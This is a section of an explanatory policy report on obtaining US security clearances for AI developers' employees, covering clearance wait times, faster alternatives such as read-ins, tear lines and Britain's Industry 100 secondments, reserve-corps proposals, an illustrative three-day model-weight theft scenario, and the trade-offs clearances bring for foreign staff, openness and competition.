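Getting a clearance can take longer if it includes access to compartmented intelligence. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with this access takes at least six months, and often closer to a year or more.

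More than half of the wait for a clearance comes after the investigators have finished. DCSA says artificial intelligence is cutting some background checks "from months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The software makes small decisions and passes the results to a person. Even if DCSA could investigate everyone instantly, a Secret clearance would still take 138 days and a Top Secret clearance 146, unless the adjudicators also worked faster.

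Other published figures are lower because they exclude the slowest cases. DCSA reported 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the first quarter of the fiscal year, but ClearanceJobs (2026) notes that it counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports the fastest investigations in more than a decade, at 44 and 57 days. Those figures also exclude the slowest 10 percent, and they cover only the investigation.

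The totals may be too low. GAO found inaccurate statistics, a calculation error at DCSA, and unmeasured time at the start of the process. The council's figure for Secret clearances across the government in one quarter fell from 104 days in one report to 92 in a later one, without explanation. Jones, who found the change, counts five different ways of timing the process in *DCSA Processing Times*.

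Waits for clearances could get longer. DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They grew partly because continuous vetting alerts that need an investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 within the quarter. The military and other agencies have also been sending more applicants.

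### Faster routes and their limits

The Department of Homeland Security has long run a clearance program for companies that operate critical infrastructure. It sponsors clearances, usually at the Secret level, for security staff who need to hear about threats but have no classified contract. A bank's security chief can get a clearance this way even if the bank has no facility clearance.

This would solve a developer's problem of finding a sponsor, but it wouldn't shorten the wait much, because applicants still go through an investigation. A developer would also have to qualify through an existing sector, most likely information technology. The department has its own delays. In September 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

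A one-time read-in is much quicker than a clearance. Officials run brief checks on someone, have her sign a nondisclosure agreement and tell her about one subject, once. In February 2018, federal officials used one-day read-ins to brief state election officials who were still waiting for clearances. A read-in works well for a warning that an executive needs to hear once, but less well in an incident that changes every few hours, because an engineer may need another approval before officials can tell her what they learned overnight.

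Interim clearances let people start work after an initial review, while the full investigation continues. They can save several months, according to experts LawAI interviewed, but some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that the clearance is of little use. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied recent data. By the end of fiscal year 2028, agencies are supposed to make most of these early decisions within 25 days for Secret-level jobs and 45 days for Top Secret-level jobs. That would help a developer bring on a new employee but would be too slow for responding to an intrusion.

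A developer's simplest shortcut may be to hire someone who already has a clearance. The Department of War takes about two days to accept an existing clearance when one of its own people changes posts. Moves between agencies can take weeks or months, even though agencies are supposed to honor each other's clearance decisions. A former official also needs a new sponsor, and anyone who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance.

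Officials can avoid the clearance process by sharing information in a form that doesn't require a clearance. A tear line, the shareable part of an intelligence report, can go to a developer's whole security team, including foreign staff. If the information is declassified, the developer can also discuss it publicly. The agency that classified the information normally makes that decision, which it can't reverse, and it may hesitate because adversaries will also see what is released. But officials can act quickly when they have a strong reason, as in early 2022, when the United States publicized intelligence about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine.

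If a threat is too sensitive even for a tear line, an agency can recommend a precaution without describing the threat. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that agencies have long run secure buildings and networks and can share their practices without revealing sources. For example, an agency that knew how a foreign intelligence service recruits cleaners could advise developers to vet their cleaners.

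### Britain's Industry 100

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has run a scheme called Industry 100 since 2017. Staff from industry work part-time in NCSC teams, often for about a day a week, while their employers keep paying them. They go through security vetting before they start.

An American clearance lets an engineer visit the government to receive classified information, whereas a British secondee does some of the government's work. She uses its rooms and networks, so her employer doesn't need secure premises. She also gets to know the officials she would have to call in an emergency. An NCSC analyst puzzled by an AI agent's behavior could ask her in person, without waiting for her company to prepare a formal reply.

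Part-time secondment has limits in an incident. A secondee who comes in only on Tuesdays can't help on a Saturday unless there is an agreement to call her. She can't share classified information with uncleared colleagues at her company, and the company loses a skilled employee one day a week. Large developers can spare staff more easily than start-ups can.

LawAI describes legal obstacles to an American version. One of the main laws for lending staff to federal agencies excludes employees of for-profit companies. Agencies can instead appoint people as special government employees, who may keep their company salaries and serve up to 130 days a year. But a criminal law bars them from working on matters that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. For example, an OpenAI engineer with OpenAI shares would need a waiver to help officials with a breach at OpenAI.

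### What developers and researchers have asked for

In its March 6, 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals to aid collaboration". It did not specify a number of people, a clearance level or a deadline.

Anthropic requested the clearances alongside classified and unclassified channels between developers and the intelligence agencies, for sharing information about cyber threats and signs that foreign actors were misusing models. A developer would need at least a few cleared people to use a classified channel. Anthropic also proposed regular cooperation to monitor what adversaries could do, including with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

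LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) examines how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. It finds that even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months. Its most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps, whose members would get their clearances in advance, train together and keep their normal jobs until the government called them up. They would have protections like those of military reservists.

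It also suggested cheaper measures. Agencies could sign contracts with outside experts before a crisis and activate them when needed, a step that usually takes a few weeks. They could hire more investigators, use interim clearances more widely and agree on how to treat past drug use.

A reserve corps would deal with the delays better than the other proposals, because members would wait for their clearances before a crisis. But LawAI expects companies to resist lending staff during a crisis, when those staff are most valuable. During the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI needed its own engineers, and it probably would not have wanted a reservist from Anthropic in its systems. The corps would be more useful when the victim is a power company or a government department. Researchers at universities and nonprofits might be easier to release than developers' staff, and would bring fewer conflicts of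 interest.

None of these proposals would help foreign researchers, whom LawAI's study explicitly excludes. No agency appears to have created a special clearance route for AI developers. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum lets agencies offer developers help with vetting staff, but passing a company's vetting does not give an employee a government security clearance.

The number of applicants shouldn't be an obstacle. More than four million people hold American clearances, according to congressional testimony in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Even if six developers each put forward 50 people, their 300 applications would be about 0.2 percent of those now pending at DCSA. Officials could process them first without noticeably delaying other applicants.

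### Who already has a clearance

No developer appears to publish how many of its staff hold security clearances, but at least one, OpenAI, has confirmed that it has some. When it announced a partnership with the national laboratories in January 2025, it said that researchers with clearances would advise on safety.

Other evidence is indirect. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, runs OpenAI's models on a supercomputer. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that in early 2026 Claude was the only AI chatbot available on those networks. But Anthropic supplied it through other companies, whose cleared employees may have done much of the work. A model can therefore run on a classified network even if few of its developer's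 staff hold clearances.

Developers have also hired people who used to have clearances. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and Anthropic from the intelligence agencies. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board. A past job doesn't prove that someone has access today, because people lose it when they leave the work that required it.

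Most of these hires seem to work on catching spies, and some of those at Anthropic watch for risks among the company's own staff. They would know how to handle a warning that a foreign intelligence service was trying to bribe an engineer. They would be less able to handle one about a weakness in how the company trains its models, and would need to explain it to a researcher with a clearance.

### Thirty responders and a three-day incident

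This example shows how much depends on preparation. Its numbers are illustrative, except the waiting times. A foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's network and takes three days to copy a model's weights. An American agency recognizes the intruders' tools. The developer has 30 people working on the incident, but 12 aren't US citizens, so only the other 18 could hold a clearance.

If the developer applies for clearances on the first morning of a theft, it will get none in time. The paperwork to start a case takes 20 days on average, so the thieves would be gone before the first background investigation began. The developer therefore depends on who already has a clearance and what else the agency is willing to do.

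The table also shows the estimated chance that two particular specialists, such as the engineer who designed the storage for the weights and the one who runs the network monitors, can both hear the warning. If *n* of the 30 can be briefed, and the specialists are as likely as the others to be among them, the chance is *n*/30 × (*n* − 1)/29.

| Situation | Responders briefed within three days | Chance that both specialists are among them |
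|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a clearance, and the agency offers no read-ins | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a clearance, but the agency reads in 4 citizens | 4 | 1% |
| 5 citizens have clearances, and the agency reads in 4 more | 9 | 8% |
| All 18 citizens have clearances | 18 | 35% |
| The agency writes a tear line | 30 | 100% |

In practice, the agency would do better than this with its four read-ins, because it would ask the developer whom to choose and could pick both specialists if they were citizens. But the chance that both are citizens is only 35 percent in this example, so no number of clearances or read-ins would make it likely that both could hear the secret.

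To be cleared in time for an incident that began on December 15, 2026, an average applicant would have had to start the process by June 1 for a Secret clearance and by April 16 for a Top Secret clearance.

The developer would therefore gain more from having a handful of cleared people on different shifts than from aiming for 18 clearances, provided that one of them had the authority to shut down part of the network without explaining why. A cleared engineer who had to persuade an uncleared manager could not share the classified reasons for the shutdown. The other responders could work from the tear line, the part of a classified report that can be shared with uncleared people.

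### Are clearances worth the trouble?

The case for clearances is strongest when a warning would lose its value if an agency removed the secret parts. For example, an agency might learn that a foreign service has approached one of a developer's employees. The employee's name would help the developer far more than general advice to check staff for foreign contacts, which any company could think of, but the agency could hardly send the name to the whole security team. If the developer's security chief had a clearance, the agency could tell the chief, who could quietly limit the employee's access while the FBI investigated.

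Cleared engineers could fix problems that classified model tests reveal. During an incident, they could also tell officials which intelligence is useful. For example, an engineer might immediately recognize that an odd file name in an intercepted message belongs to one of the company's unreleased models, a connection an analyst might miss.

The most obvious harm is to foreign researchers. LawAI notes that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States. If promotion or interesting work came to depend on a clearance, some of them would leave, perhaps for a competitor abroad. The Commerce Department already gave them reason to worry in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models (Fortune, 2026). Developers can limit the harm by keeping classified work separate and small, so that nobody needs a clearance to train or study a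 model. This works for espionage warnings, but it works badly if the person who has to fix a model isn't cleared to hear what is wrong with it.

A cleared engineer may also learn things she can't use. Suppose she learns that a foreign service is exploiting an unknown flaw in software her company relies on. The company stays exposed if she leaves the software in place, but if she replaces it, a colleague reviewing her code will ask why, and answering honestly would be a crime. Officials should therefore decide before the briefing what she may do and how she may explain it, for example as a "routine security update". If they can't agree on any action she could take, there is little point in briefing her.

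The limits on speech worry people who want developers to be open about risks. A safety researcher who has seen classified test results may have to send her next paper to the government for review. If she thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model, she can't tell a journalist what the tests found. She can still go to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but she has to find the right office and trust it. CSET has proposed a secure line for developers' employees to report threats to national security, with protection from retaliation. Developers could also keep the researchers who write their public safety reports out of classified work, so that those researchers can speak freely, though about fewer things.

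CSET warns that if the government hides too much about what frontier models can do, other countries may mistrust it and people outside government can't prepare. Clearances make it easy for officials to inform developers, so officials may feel less pressure to write an unclassified version that everyone can read.

Cleared companies could gain a commercial advantage. Their staff would learn which attacks to defend against, and might pick up what the military wants to buy. Small companies would have more trouble getting clearances, because the waits are long and approved rooms are expensive. The government could offer the same briefings to every developer that meets published criteria, and send the others tear lines, which are versions cleared for wider release. It could also borrow the "ethical walls" that LawAI suggests for outside experts in government, which keep people away from decisions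 that could benefit their employers. Such walls would prevent the most blatant abuses, but engineers could still draw on what they heard in briefings when planning their companies' products.

A developer with cleared staff also depends on its sponsor's continued support. In early 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). If a developer's clearances depend on a contract, it can lose both at once, possibly while a foreign intelligence service is attacking it. To avoid this, the company might accept terms it would otherwise refuse. An agency that buys nothing from the developer would be a safer sponsor, under rules that base clearances on the threat rather than on the company's cooperation. Homeland Security's program comes closest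 to this, although the president could still tell the department whom to exclude.

A clearance makes an engineer a more attractive target for foreign spies, who could get a developer's secrets and the government's from the same person. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in its stock-market filing, warns of applicants with false identities and of states putting pressure on existing staff. CSIS similarly warns that closer work between the national laboratories and AI companies gives spies more ways in. Background checks and continuous vetting should catch some of the people who would cause trouble, including some a company would miss, but they don't catch everyone. Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, had a Top Secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files in 2013.
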